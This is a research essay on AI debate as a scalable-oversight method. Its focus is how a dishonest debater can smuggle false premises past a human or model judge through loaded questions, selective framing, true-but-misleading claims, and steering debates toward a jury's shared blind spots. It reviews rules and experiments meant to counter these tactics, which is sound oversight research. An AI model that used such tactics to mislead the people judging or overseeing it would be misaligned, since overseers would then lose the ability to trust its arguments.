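In the first three pairings, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when the judge saw only the answer. In the last two, the critic had no clear advantage. The judges in those two pairings also checked less for themselves once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise what each side said. The gain for the larger Qwen models shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt.

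With only five pairings, it is hard to know which condition matters most. A later version of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds a mathematics test, places more emphasis on the judge, and reports that debate helps when the judge is above a certain capability level.

In one example, a judge disregarded a sound objection. A program printed 4 when given 0, where the right output was 1, and the critic pointed out that it failed on 0. The judge drew up a table that wrongly showed the program handling 0 as a special case, and approved the program with 99% confidence. The director would make a similar mistake if she read the delivery record and misremembered what it said.

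Elasky and colleagues call it "frame inheritance" when a judge or critic checks an answer against the proposer's description of the problem instead of the problem itself. This caused most of the errors on the visual puzzles, in which a model is given pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In one consultancy, the proposer said that the answer consisted of four quadrants, each a copy or mirror image of the original grid. The judge checked rows against this description and approved the answer, although 165 cells were wrong. It didn't test the description on an example grid that contradicted it.

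In a debate on the same puzzle, the critic objected that the answer contained the original grid more than once, then dropped the point. The judge checked the objection against all five examples and rejected the answer. So an objection can lead a judge to abandon a frame even when the debater who raised it doesn't press it. Having the examples also helped the judge. The director has no such examples, so she would need B to show her a log.

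The judge did about as well after seeing only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening statement as it did after a full debate. But Elasky and colleagues measured single verdicts and didn't train on them, so rebuttals could still matter against a critic that has learned to bluff, and they did matter for Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge.

### Disputed premises and model judges

Carro and colleagues gave model judges the same kind of debates they gave their human participants, including one about whether a market for supersonic flights existed. These debates resemble the hospital case more than debates about mathematics do, because the two sides argue openly about premises. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

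| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant, while the decline for Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly missed significance. In most of the other settings, models did not gain nearly as much as people did. Models had less to gain, since these two already answered far more questions correctly than the human participants did. But a judge whose accuracy falls has been persuaded of something false, and the hospital would have gotten more accurate answers from Claude Sonnet 4 before the debate than after it.

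Carro and colleagues tried several ways of combining models' verdicts, but none significantly improved accuracy. When copies of one model discussed a debate, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. If every copy of a model accepts the phrase "the warning they received", discussion is unlikely to help, but a different model might question whether they received a warning.

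### What checkable answers leave out

Mathematics suits these experiments because researchers can compare the judge's verdicts with known answers. Bad premises are also easier to expose in mathematics, since a judge can often disprove one by substituting a number. But the director's model can't determine where the alert went, however well it reasons, if the delivery record isn't in the transcript.

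The premises of competition problems are also already settled. Kenton and colleagues told the solver that all the questions were solvable, so calling a problem flawed was a way to try to win without solving it, and a critic's complaints about wording were usually quibbles. A judge could safely ignore both. In the hospital debate, "your question assumes that they saw the alert" may be the most important point anyone makes, but a judge used to mathematics could dismiss it as another quibble.

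Elasky and colleagues ran into this problem with BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. In one task, a program had to produce a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last. The range from 1 to 10 January contains ten days, but the benchmark's test expected nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, which the judge approved and the test marked wrong. In the team's earlier experiments on this benchmark, after a debate, judges had approved 90% of the answers that the tests rejected, compared with 30% when they saw only the proposed answer. The researchers traced the difference to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions.

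They then reviewed all 1,140 tasks, recorded 552 cases of ambiguity, and rewrote tasks or tests so that each had one reasonable reading. They dropped four tasks they couldn't fix. Removing ambiguity makes sense for measuring whether a judge can spot programming errors, but it also removes the disputes about framing that a judge would face elsewhere.

In a pilot debate on mathematics, an unresolved ambiguity led to a wrong answer. The problem, about handing out sweets to 25 students, contained the phrase "regardless of how many questions", which the proposer took to allow any division of the students. That reading gave the incorrect answer of 300. The critic checked the arithmetic and called the derivation sound but never questioned the reading, so a judge would have had no objection to consider.

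No debater beats an opponent by using a framing the opponent objected to, either in the five transcripts that Kenton and colleagues print or in the debates that Elasky and colleagues excerpt. This is weak evidence that such wins are rare, because both teams chose their examples to illustrate other things. Such wins are also hard to recognise without knowing the right answer, and harder still if the transcript's reader accepts the framing too.

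Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will extend to "fuzzy tasks", which have no answer key, but they haven't yet tested it on them. One of their findings suggests that ways of pleasing a judge may carry over to new problems more easily than skill at solving them. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, the solver trained to please the judge could still do so on new problems, while the solver trained on verified answers did worse on new problems than before. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If a model judge tends to accept whatever follows "why did they", a debater could learn that from arguments about servers and use it in arguments about other topics.

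## Debate rules that let a debater contest a framing

In most of the experiments described so far, the debaters took turns writing, and an honest debater had no way to make its opponent deal with an objection. In 2019 a team at OpenAI tried to design rules that would force a debater to respond. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how people playing the AI systems kept finding ways to argue for wrong answers, and how the team changed the rules in response. The team wasn't studying smuggled premises as such, but some of its rules expose them well, while others protect them from challenge.

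### Wrong answers built from true statements

Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges who didn't know the physics to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

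In the early debates, the debaters exchanged messages of up to 350 characters. These debates didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on the task and could question the debaters. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what that meant and added a new question.

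Dishonest debaters also took control of the framework, or how the problem was broken down. They often framed the problem selectively, breaking it down in the wrong way and then making claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Honest debaters who could only attack the other side's framework seemed to do worse than those who proposed their own. The team therefore had both debaters write at the same time, each making a case and attacking the other's.

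In the hospital debate, A could argue like this for blaming the operators:

1. The monitoring program sent an alert 20 minutes before the failure.
2. Two operators were on duty.
3. They took no action before the failure.

All three claims are true. A hasn't written "ignored" or "the warning they received", so B has no offending phrase to quote. But the director will probably conclude that the operators saw the alert and did nothing.

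### Following the outage through recursion

To stop debaters from changing the subject, the team introduced recursion, a rule that narrows the debate round by round to one disputed claim. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four claims. They object to parts of each other's arguments, then concede or challenge the objections against them. The next round is about one of the challenged objections, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

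Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The honest debater disputes a supporting claim that five of them are up to 10, when only four are. The dishonest debater defends this claim by saying there are two primes between 5 and 10. The judge can now settle the debate by checking a few numbers.

Someone has to choose which objection the next round will be about. Barnes told Filan (2021) in an interview that the judge would only be guessing, because two physicists may each insist that the other has made a mistake. But the debaters know which mistake is real. Under a later version of the rules, a debater could give up a small part of its score to choose the objection. An honest debater regains the points by reaching the flaw and winning, while a dishonest one loses them because it finds no flaw. The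 rule therefore penalises quibbling without requiring the judge to recognise it.

Recursion doesn't help B with A's three true claims, though. Suppose B can dispute only a listed claim, and the next round settles whether that claim is true:

| B disputes | The next round is about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | Whether the program sent an alert | A shows the program's record and wins |
| Claim 2 | Who was on duty | A shows the staff rota and wins |
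| Claim 3 | Whether the operators took any action | A shows the activity log and wins |
| None of them | There is no next round | The director sees three unchallenged claims |

The premise that the operators saw the alert remains in place in every row. B can even lose the whole debate by disputing claim 3, because the director would be ruling on that claim, and it is true.

Recursion works better when the premise is part of a single claim. If A had written "they ignored the alert they received", B could have objected that no alert reached them, and the next round would have been about whether one did. If B had only denied that they ignored it, the next round would have been about how they responded, without questioning whether the alert arrived.

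The 2019 rules did let debaters object to the overall structure of an argument. In 2020 the team gave such objections a permanent place by adding a meta-debate question to every round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" With this question, the outage debate could go differently:

1. A makes the same three claims and answers the meta-debate question by saying that they show the operators caused the outage.
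2. B accepts all three claims and disputes only that answer.
3. In the next round, A has to explain how the three claims support its conclusion, and writes that the operators had 20 minutes' warning.
4. B objects that they had no warning, because the alert went to a mailbox they couldn't open.
5. The last round is about where the alert went, and the director reads one line of the delivery record.

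The meta-debate question exposes the premise because A has to state it in step 3. A more careful debater might instead offer more true statements, for example that the hospital's rules require operators to act on alerts and that the monitoring program had worked all year. B would then have to dispute the meta-debate question again. The rules limit the number of rounds, so if A can keep doing this until the last round, the director has to decide for herself whether A's true statements support its conclusion.

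When B is about to win on the delivery record, A could also use the meta-debate question to try to move the debate back to the broad question of which answer is better. Penalizing debaters for choosing the topic discourages this, but a penalty small enough for B to accept may not deter A from trying once or twice.

### Judging which answer is better

Irving and colleagues originally had the judge decide which debater gave "the most true, useful information". The OpenAI team tried having judges decide whether claims were true or false, but this was difficult when a claim rested on a false premise. Barnes gave Filan the example, discussed by Russell and Strawson, of saying that the king of France is bald when France has no king. The team then had judges decide which of two answers was better.

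This helps with a question such as "did the operators dismiss the warning they received?" The director doesn't have to work out whether "no" is true, false or neither, because "they received no warning" is a better answer than "yes" or "no" on any theory. It also lets B respond to claim 3 without the meta-debate question. "They took no action because no alert reached them" is more accurate and helpful than "they took no action", although both are true.

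B can give such an answer only if the rules let debaters choose their own answers. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater one of two prepared statements and told it not to concede or abandon that statement. If both statements had presupposed that the operators received a warning, neither debater could have denied the warning without breaking the rules.

Asking for the better answer also lets debaters argue about what makes an answer good. Barnes described a competitive debate in which one team argued that the judges should favour its answer because doing so would make debating more fun and so benefit students. A might similarly argue that blaming the operators is the better answer because staff will then take alerts more seriously. Barnes doubted that a rule could exclude such appeals without also preventing debates about what someone should do. The director can at least ask A to state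 the standard and let B dispute it.

### Questioning an earlier copy of the debater

Recursion also made it easier for a dishonest debater to change the meaning of a word between rounds, because each round deals with only a small part of the argument. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, one debater argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water after the air escapes, but the ice and air together don't. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which step its opponent attacked.

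The team's remedy was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater as it was when it wrote a claim, and the opponent can later question that copy. The copy has no access to what came later in the debate, so it can't tell which meaning will turn out to be convenient. Questions and answers are each limited to 200 characters. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time until a debater quotes from it.

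This rule is probably the team's best for exposing a smuggled premise, because it makes A state explicitly what it had taken for granted. B could ask the copy of A that wrote claim 3, "When they took no action, did the operators know about the alert?" If the copy says yes, B can produce the delivery record. If it says no, B can quote that answer against A's conclusion.

The copy might also answer inconsistently. Under the suggested rule, a debater can ask a question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. If A's copy says yes 70% of the time and no otherwise, B has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 0.3¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of getting both answers in ten attempts. B can then show the director the contradiction.

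But the freedom to choose among answers also helps a dishonest questioner. Suppose B's copy is honest but words its answer badly 5% of the time, for instance by writing "the alert they missed". In ten attempts, A has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one such answer, and can show it to the director while hiding the rest. Showing her all ten would protect B, but would give her more to read.

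### Asking what the question means

Some of the physics problems were ambiguous. In 2020 the team added a question-definer, a person the debaters could ask what the original question meant. The question-definer knew no more physics than the judge and saw neither the debate nor the correct answer, but could read similar problems to learn which simplifications were usual.

In the outage debate, B could ask whether "caused" covers a failure to prevent something. If the director meant only actions that brought the system down, A would have to drop its argument about the alert. The answer would settle the definition before the debaters spent any of the debate arguing over it.

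A question-definer is less useful when the question contains a false premise. Suppose the director asks "why did the operators ignore the alert?", wrongly believing that they did. The question-definer could truthfully report that she means the alert sent 20 minutes before the failure, and that "ignore" means seeing it and doing nothing. This clarifies the question without correcting its premise. A could then present the definition as an official finding that the operators saw the alert. To prevent this, the question-definer would need to be able to reply that the question assumes something the debaters may dispute.

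### When silence counts as agreement

Under the 2019 rules, the judge could take a claim to be true if both debaters agreed on it. If a debate ended early because the debaters had conceded every objection, the judge was to assume that each conceded objection was probably valid and that there were no obvious good objections to the unchallenged claims.

Judges are instructed to assume that an unchallenged claim had no obvious objection, because they see only one path through a large argument and have to trust the rest. Barnes told Filan that a transcript should convince a judge only on the assumption that the unchallenged answers were correct. But listeners normally accept presuppositions that nobody questions, and the instruction turns this habit into something like a rule of evidence. If debater A writes "the warning they received" and debater B objects to something else, the judge is supposed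 to assume that there was no obvious objection to the claim that they received a warning.

B's silence is some evidence for the premise, but its strength depends on how often B objects to false premises and to true ones. Suppose the director initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a warning arrived, and that B objects to 80% of false premises and 10% of true ones. Silence then raises the probability to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%. If word limits force B to drop half of its objections, silence raises the probability only to about 61%. In both cases, a director who treated the premise as settled would be overconfident.

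Concessions can mislead the director too. Suppose A objects that the operators had ignored alerts on other nights. B expects to beat this objection 80% of the time if they debate it, but has an 85% chance of winning if it concedes the point and talks about the storage unit, so its best move is to concede. She then assumes the objection was probably valid, even though B would probably have beaten it. Barnes and colleagues noticed this kind of problem and were fairly sure their instruction was wrong, but they hadn't settled on a better one.

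Restrictions on late arguments also make it harder for B to contest a premise it overlooked at first. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a blog post from May 2026, recommends borrowing a rule from American policy debate competitions, where speakers can't introduce new arguments in their closing speeches. The aim is to stop critics from saving their attack for the final turn, when nobody can answer it. In the comments, Ethan Elasky, who led some of the experiments on model judges, suggests allowing a late argument if it responds directly to a new development.

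This rule is hard to apply to a presupposition. Suppose A uses the phrase "the warning they received" in its first speech, and B notices only in its last speech that the phrase assumes there was a warning. A can say that B could have objected earlier, but B's lateness is at least partly A's doing, because A never stated the premise outright.

### When rejecting a question looks evasive

Barnes and colleagues expected dishonest debaters to avoid committing to anything under cross-examination, for example by saying that a claim "is framed in the wrong way". A debater who gives this answer should not be able to use the claim later. In the iceberg example, a debater might also say that neither of the two meanings offered is correct. The team suggests that the opponent try rephrasing the question, then show the judge the reply as evidence of evasion.

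These are sensible responses to someone who won't say what "the iceberg" means. But "neither" is also the right answer to a false dilemma, and saying that a claim is wrongly framed is a good way to start answering a loaded question. Walton calls loaded questions a tactic of entrapment, and cross-examination gives a debater a chance to use them.

The ban on using a claim later doesn't hurt B, because B doesn't want to use the claim that the operators ignored the alert. But the director may think B is hiding something. Suppose A uses 108 characters to ask B's copy, "Why did the night operators ignore the alert sent 20 minutes before the failure? Were they careless or busy?" If B replies only that the question is wrongly framed, A can quote the reply and call it a dodge.

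B can do better within the 200-character limit by answering, "Neither. The alert went to a mailbox the night shift can't open, so they never saw it. The delivery record shows this." In 118 characters, B rejects the premise, states the fact and tells the director where to check. The limit therefore leaves plenty of room to contest one smuggled premise.

Several premises don't. A could ask, "Why did the night team again skip the usual inbox check and ignore an alert, when a quick restart would have saved the system?" In 126 characters, A has assumed that the operators had done this before, that the hospital has a usual inbox check, that they skipped it, that they ignored an alert and that a restart would have worked. B could deny everything in 161 characters:

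"There was no earlier lapse. No rule requires an inbox check. They checked their inbox. The alert never reached them. A restart can't fix a worn-out storage unit."

That leaves 39 characters, enough to mention evidence for one of the five denials. Answering each premise as fully as B answered the earlier question would take about 550 characters. The director would see a short, natural question followed by unsupported denials, and might well find the question more believable.

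The 2019 rules let debaters cross-examine an earlier claim, objection or answer, but they don't list questions, so B also can't ask A's copy whether its question assumes that the alert arrived. Adding questions to the list would be a simple improvement.

Another improvement would be to give debaters an accepted way to refuse a premise. In a dialogue game that the philosopher Charles Hamblin described in 1970, a player asked to choose between two statements may reply that they are not committed to either. This is an ordinary move and doesn't suggest bad faith. To keep A from using this reply to evade questions, the director could require the debater to name the premise it rejects. B can do this easily, but a debater dodging a fair question about what "the iceberg" means would struggle to find a premise to reject.

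### Short turns

In each round, a debater gets at most 250 characters, about 40 words, for its whole argument and another 250 for all its objections. Short turns have been part of debate since Irving and colleagues proposed it. They prevent a debater from winning by sheer length and keep each round small enough for a judge to check. Barnes writes in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* that by August 2020, judges in the OpenAI experiments had five minutes and ruled only on the final round.

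Character limits favour the debater who takes something for granted. "The warning they received" takes 25 characters, and a useful objection to it takes three or four times as many. Limits also affect how debaters argue. Speaking time in policy debate is fixed, so many speakers read at around 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments. AI debaters under a strict character limit would probably learn to compress their arguments too, and presupposing a claim is a very efficient way to do that.

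One of the team's space-saving devices could make this worse. A debater may label a piece of text with a number and use the number afterwards. The judge can trust that the number stands for exactly that text, but not that the text is true. If A labels "the alert they ignored" as (3), it can later write that "(3) came 20 minutes before the failure" without repeating the disputed word "ignored".

Longer turns would give B more room to contest a framing, but they would also give A more room to introduce new premises. It might be better to keep the main argument short and give objections to framing a separate allowance, much as cross-examination happens outside the main debate. A could also use this allowance to quibble, so each use would need a small penalty, like the one for choosing where to recurse.

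### Agreeing on premises first

In pragma-dialectics, the parties settle their starting points before they argue. Barnes considered a more ambitious rule that would make debaters write down every claim they might need and then argue only by referring to that list. She told Filan that she gave up the idea because there are far too many possible claims, especially when an opponent is looking for a question that the list doesn't answer.

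Requiring complete arguments in advance would also give up much of debate's theoretical appeal. Elasky notes in his comments on the blog post that this requirement limits debate to problems in the complexity class MA, roughly those whose whole solution is short enough for the judge to check. He adds that, according to Barnes, early practical uses of debate may look like this anyway.

A list of agreed premises could be much shorter than a list of every claim. For the outage, it might include that the system was down for five hours, that the program sent an alert and that two operators were on duty. The list would omit whether the alert reached them, so A would have to argue that it did. Silence would no longer amount to agreement, because a premise would count as agreed only if both debaters had listed it.

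Other dialogue systems already keep such records. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) describes a game with a shared store of agreements, separate from the record of what each participant has claimed. When a participant retracts a claim, the system removes it from both. This would help B if B had mistakenly conceded that the operators saw the alert.

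These records can still miss presuppositions. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), a language model gives every sentence exactly one label, such as claim, question or concession, and the system updates each speaker's commitments from that label. Any sentence containing "why" counts as a demand for justification, so "Why did they ignore the alert?" would be recorded as A asking for a reason, and probably not as A claiming that they ignored it. Someone would have to extract that premise and enter it separately. Models that look for presuppositions also tend to reject harmless ones.

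### Checklists of critical questions

Walton and two other argumentation theorists, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, catalogued common patterns of argument and questions that test each one. *TRACE* (2026) puts the number at about sixty patterns. For instance, when someone argues from an effect to its cause, a judge can ask whether something else might have produced the effect.

Language models can help write such questions. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning entry in that year's competition. The entry gave a model an argument, the patterns it contained and a template of questions for each pattern. The prompt defined critical questions as ones that judge an argument by "unmasking the assumptions held by the premises". The model wrote several questions, and another prompt told it to act as a strict and sceptical judge and pick the best three. *Measuring AI Accountability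 Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) puts matching critical questions to models about their moral reasoning and scores the replies.

TRACE scores an argument partly by the proportion of applicable questions it answers. A could score 90% on this measure by answering nine of ten questions, even if the unanswered one was whether the alert reached anyone. A judge would do better to treat an unanswered question as a disputed premise and check whether A's conclusion depends on it.

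Liu and colleagues propose a checklist for debate judges, based on checklists for courtroom judges. Before reaching a verdict, judges would assess the evidence for each side, the logic of the arguments and the responses to counterarguments. A's false dilemma could pass all of these checks. A has good evidence that the update worked, A's argument is valid, and if B didn't notice the missing option, A has no counterargument to answer. The checklist needs another item, such as "what does this debater assume that the other side hasn't accepted?"

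Liu and colleagues also point out that such checklists have made judges' decisions more consistent with each other. That is valuable in court, where similar cases should have similar outcomes. In AI debate, though, judges who all accept the same smuggled premise already agree, so consistency doesn't show that a checklist has made them more accurate.

### A separate ruling on the question

Developers could also borrow the courtroom practice of ruling on a disputed question before anyone answers it. Unlike a court, they can send the question to another judge first, so that the director never sees a question whose premise is rejected. The other judge would need to see only the question, the list of agreed premises and B's objection.

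Barnes suggested similar measures to Filan. The debaters could hold a separate debate about whether a claim used a dubious persuasive strategy, monitors could watch for anything suspicious, or the rules could ban some kinds of rhetoric. Presuppositions would be hard to ban, since debaters can't write without them. A separate debate would work better, as long as it was limited to whether anyone had supported a particular phrase.

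The blog post on policy debate praises cross-examination for letting speakers contest the framing and the judges' criteria. But Elasky, a former competitive debater, replies that the most competitive American formats have degenerated, and that teams often don't debate the announced topic at all. If B could win by attacking A's framing without discussing the outage, both debaters would learn to argue about framing. A successful objection should therefore remove the premise and return the debate to the director's question, without deciding the winner.

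### What researchers have tried

There appears to be no published measurement of how often any of these rules stops a smuggled premise. The table gives the closest tests.

| Rule | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Recursion | Human debates on physics problems, 2019 and 2020 |
| Meta-debate question and question-definer | Human debates on physics problems, 2020 |
| Cross-examination | Human debates that imitated an earlier copy of the debater |
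| List of agreed premises | Dialogue systems other than AI debate |
| Critical questions | Language models writing and answering them outside debate |
| Checklist for judges | Courtrooms |
| Separate ruling on a question | Courtrooms |

The team ran the human debates to find ways dishonest debaters could win, and changed the rules in response. It didn't set out to compare one rule with another. Because people can't be copied, the debaters could only approximate cross-examination. If an answer surprised the questioner, both debaters went back to the earlier round and replayed the debate from there, which depended on both acting in good faith.

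In August 2020, Barnes invited people skilled at argument and deception to try to beat the team's trained honest debaters, and said the team might later offer prizes for dishonest wins. The team soon became more concerned about obfuscated arguments, which none of its rules could fix.

More recent experiments have mostly used simpler formats. Carro and colleagues' debaters wrote for three rounds under a word limit and were told to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric" and to point out flaws in each other's arguments. The format had no recursion, meta-debate question or cross-examination. Carro and colleagues' results, like those of Liu and colleagues, therefore show how people judge debates without the rules that might best expose a smuggled premise.

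## Framings that an opponent cannot or will not contest

Debate rules can let debater B contest a premise, but B may have no reason to object if both debaters need the premise to defend their answers, or if both expect the judge to believe it already. And if the other debater misleads the judge using only true statements, B has no false statement to deny.

### Questions and answers that share a premise

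Suppose the hospital's director asks "why did the operators ignore the alert?" She tells A to defend "because they were careless" and B to defend "because they were handling an emergency". Both answers are false, since the alert never reached the operators. If B produces the delivery record to show this, B refutes its own answer as well as A's, and the director still has to pick one of them.

The judge could declare a question void, but scoring alone can't make debaters object only to bad questions. Suppose A expects to win 60% of the time. If a void question counts as half a win for each side, B gains by attacking the question, because half a win is better than a 40% chance of a whole one. B would gain just as much if the question were fair. If a void question counts as a loss for both, neither debater will attack the question, however false its premise.

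Researchers can easily build a shared premise into an experiment. In one pair of statements that Carro and colleagues used, the US Army is working with the University of Hawai'i on 3D printing. The aim is to treat injured soldiers in one statement and to manufacture more military equipment in the other. Both would be false if there were no such collaboration, and both could be true if the collaboration had both aims. Carro and colleagues took the true statements from reliable sources, so the collaboration is presumably real. But no specialist checked the pairs, and a debate could not have exposed a mistake that both statements shared, because the debaters had to stick to their statements.

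A debate between two fixed answers is a false dilemma whenever the right answer is missing. B can name the missing option if A offers a false dilemma, but neither debater is assigned to do so if the developer offers one. Researchers can't detect this problem from the accuracy figures in their experiments, because they generally use pairs in which one answer is correct.

### Letting debaters choose their answers

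Letting debaters choose which listed answer to defend doesn't help when every listed answer is wrong. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried a variant with this choice in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. It can spare a debater from defending a wrong answer when the other is right, but both of the director's answers about the alert are wrong.

A better format drops the pair of answers. In the 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the solver wrote its own answer and the judge decided only whether it was correct. "Correct" and "incorrect" cover every possibility, so if A answered "because they were careless", B could win by showing that the operators never saw the alert, without having to defend another explanation. Over many debates, A should learn to answer "they didn't ignore it, because it never reached them". But the judge would have to accept that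 as a correct answer to a "why" question, and a judge could easily mark it down for not answering the question.

If debaters choose their answers freely, as Irving and colleagues originally proposed, B can answer that no alert reached the night shift. But A has the same freedom and may choose a vague answer that is hard to refute, such as "a combination of human and technical factors".

Letting the debaters choose their own answers also won't help if the director is sure that the operators ignored the alert. Each debater will choose the answer most likely to win, and both may decide to explain why the operators ignored it.

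### When contesting the premise would lose

Suppose the question is whether the operators caused the outage, and the director firmly believes that they saw the alert. If B contests this, it wins 35% of the time, because the director tends to dismiss the delivery record as a technicality. If B accepts that the operators saw the alert but argues that they were busy with an emergency, it wins 45% of the time, so training would teach B to accept the premise.

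If B wins this way, the verdict is right for the wrong reason. The hospital might hire more night staff and leave the alerts going to a mailbox that nobody on the shift can open. The director would also become more confident in her mistaken belief that the operators saw the alert. She may take the apparent agreement of two opponents who disagree about everything else as strong confirmation, when both were only telling her what she already believed.

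Every debate needs some shared premises. Kenton and colleagues told their judge that a solution could use standard definitions and well-known facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proof, but should fail if it relied on an advanced result without proving it. This works because mathematics has something like an agreed syllabus, but there is no equivalent list of what a hospital director may take for granted about night shifts.

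### Letting the critic overrule some of the judge's answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to make debate less dependent on what the judge believes. He models the judge as a function

*H* : *X* → Δ*Y*

which takes a question from the set *X* and gives a probability for each answer in the set *Y*. The answers are probabilities because people don't always answer the same way twice. Asking more often averages out random errors, but not a systematic one such as the director's assumption that a sent alert is a received alert.

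Irving therefore assumes that the judge, *H*, is wrong about only a small share of questions, though nobody knows which ones. If μ describes how often each question comes up, the chance that *H* is wrong about a question drawn from μ is at most ε.

His protocol has one debater, Alice, defend a statement while another, Bob, attacks it:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as ones the judge may get wrong.
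2. The rule may mark at most a share ε of the questions in μ.
3. Whenever the debate depends on the judge's answer to a marked question, Bob may replace that answer with any other.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors in a share ε of the judge's answers. In the hospital debate, A would be Alice and B would be Bob. A's case against the operators depends on the answer to "did the alert reach the night shift?" The director would say yes, but B could change her answer to no without persuading her, and A's case would fail.

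An honest debater in Alice's position would face the same treatment. If it blamed the storage unit based only on one error log, its opponent could change the director's answer about that log. The debater would need several separate arguments, such as the log, a technician's inspection and the unit's failure in a later test.

### What the error rate refers to

Irving points out that the protocol is misleading until someone says whether μ describes the questions people normally face or the questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judge. Suppose the director is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, mostly ones about what her staff must have known. If debaters learn to steer half of all debates towards the questions she gets wrong, she will be wrong in about half of the debates, even though her error rate on ordinary questions is still 1%. Developers could instead measure μ on the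 debate questions, but they would then have little reason to expect a low error rate.

Bob's rule is also too large to write down, since it has to cover every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking it about each question as it arises. Developers could test Cliff on sample questions to make sure it doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out in advance which of the judge's answers might matter, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid this.

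In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when many important questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers by giving expert teams more time. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He conceded that the second method "isn't amazing", since it bases ε on whether the system still makes progress and not on how often people are wrong.

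Wei Dai also used an analogy to raise a more basic problem. In it, the judge is an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Only a tiny fraction of all questions about programs are relevant to that one, so Bob can change the answers to all the relevant questions and stay within his limit. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Irving did not address this problem in his reply.

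The same thing could happen in the hospital. All the questions about that night's alert, the storage unit and the operators together make up a tiny share of the questions a director could face. If B may change the answers to all of them, A can't establish anything about the outage, true or false. The protocol would protect the director from her own assumptions, but it would never find anyone at fault. Measuring ε only over questions about this outage would avoid that, but then Wei Dai's other objection applies, because nobody knows how often the director is wrong about those questions.

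Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single error rate is too simple. A tired judge makes fairly random mistakes, whereas a manipulated judge makes mistakes in a direction the manipulator has chosen. Smuggled premises cause these directed mistakes, so a theory of judge error that ignores direction will miss much of the danger.

### Juries

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) addresses the same weakness. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, it shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that juries could reduce the risk. In a talk on the subject, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) adds that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but that pooling their votes can amplify an error they share.

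A simple calculation shows both effects. Suppose each juror is right 70% of the time on most questions, but only 30% of the time on whether staff ignored a warning, because most people assume that an alert was read if it was sent. Within each type of question, the jurors vote independently and the majority decides.

| Question | One juror right | Majority of five right | Majority of nine right |
|---|---|---|---|
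| Most questions | 70% | 84% | 90% |
| Whether staff ignored a warning | 30% | 16% | 10% |

If one debate in ten depends on whether staff ignored a warning, a jury of nine is right 82% of the time overall and a single juror 66%, so a developer who tested both would prefer the jury. But if a dishonest debater learns to make every debate depend on that question, the jury is right 10% of the time and the single juror 30%.

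Juries of language models are less independent than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of ten model judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth gives

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

which matches the figure they report. If the correlation stayed at 0.21, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families carried only about as much information as two independent votes, and that no way of weighting the votes could recover a third.

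Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. A developer could include some cases in which an alert never arrived and see whether the whole panel blames the staff. But someone has to think of that premise before testing for it, and the most dangerous shared premises are probably the ones the developer holds too.

Carro and colleagues provide some early evidence on which juries work. Confidence-weighted voting was the best of their methods for groups of people. Among models, discussion raised the accuracy of varied seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The judges on each varied panel had different assigned personas as well as different underlying models, so it is unclear which helped. The debaters also argued for fixed statements and had no chance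 to search for a blind spot that the whole jury shared.

### Misleading with true statements

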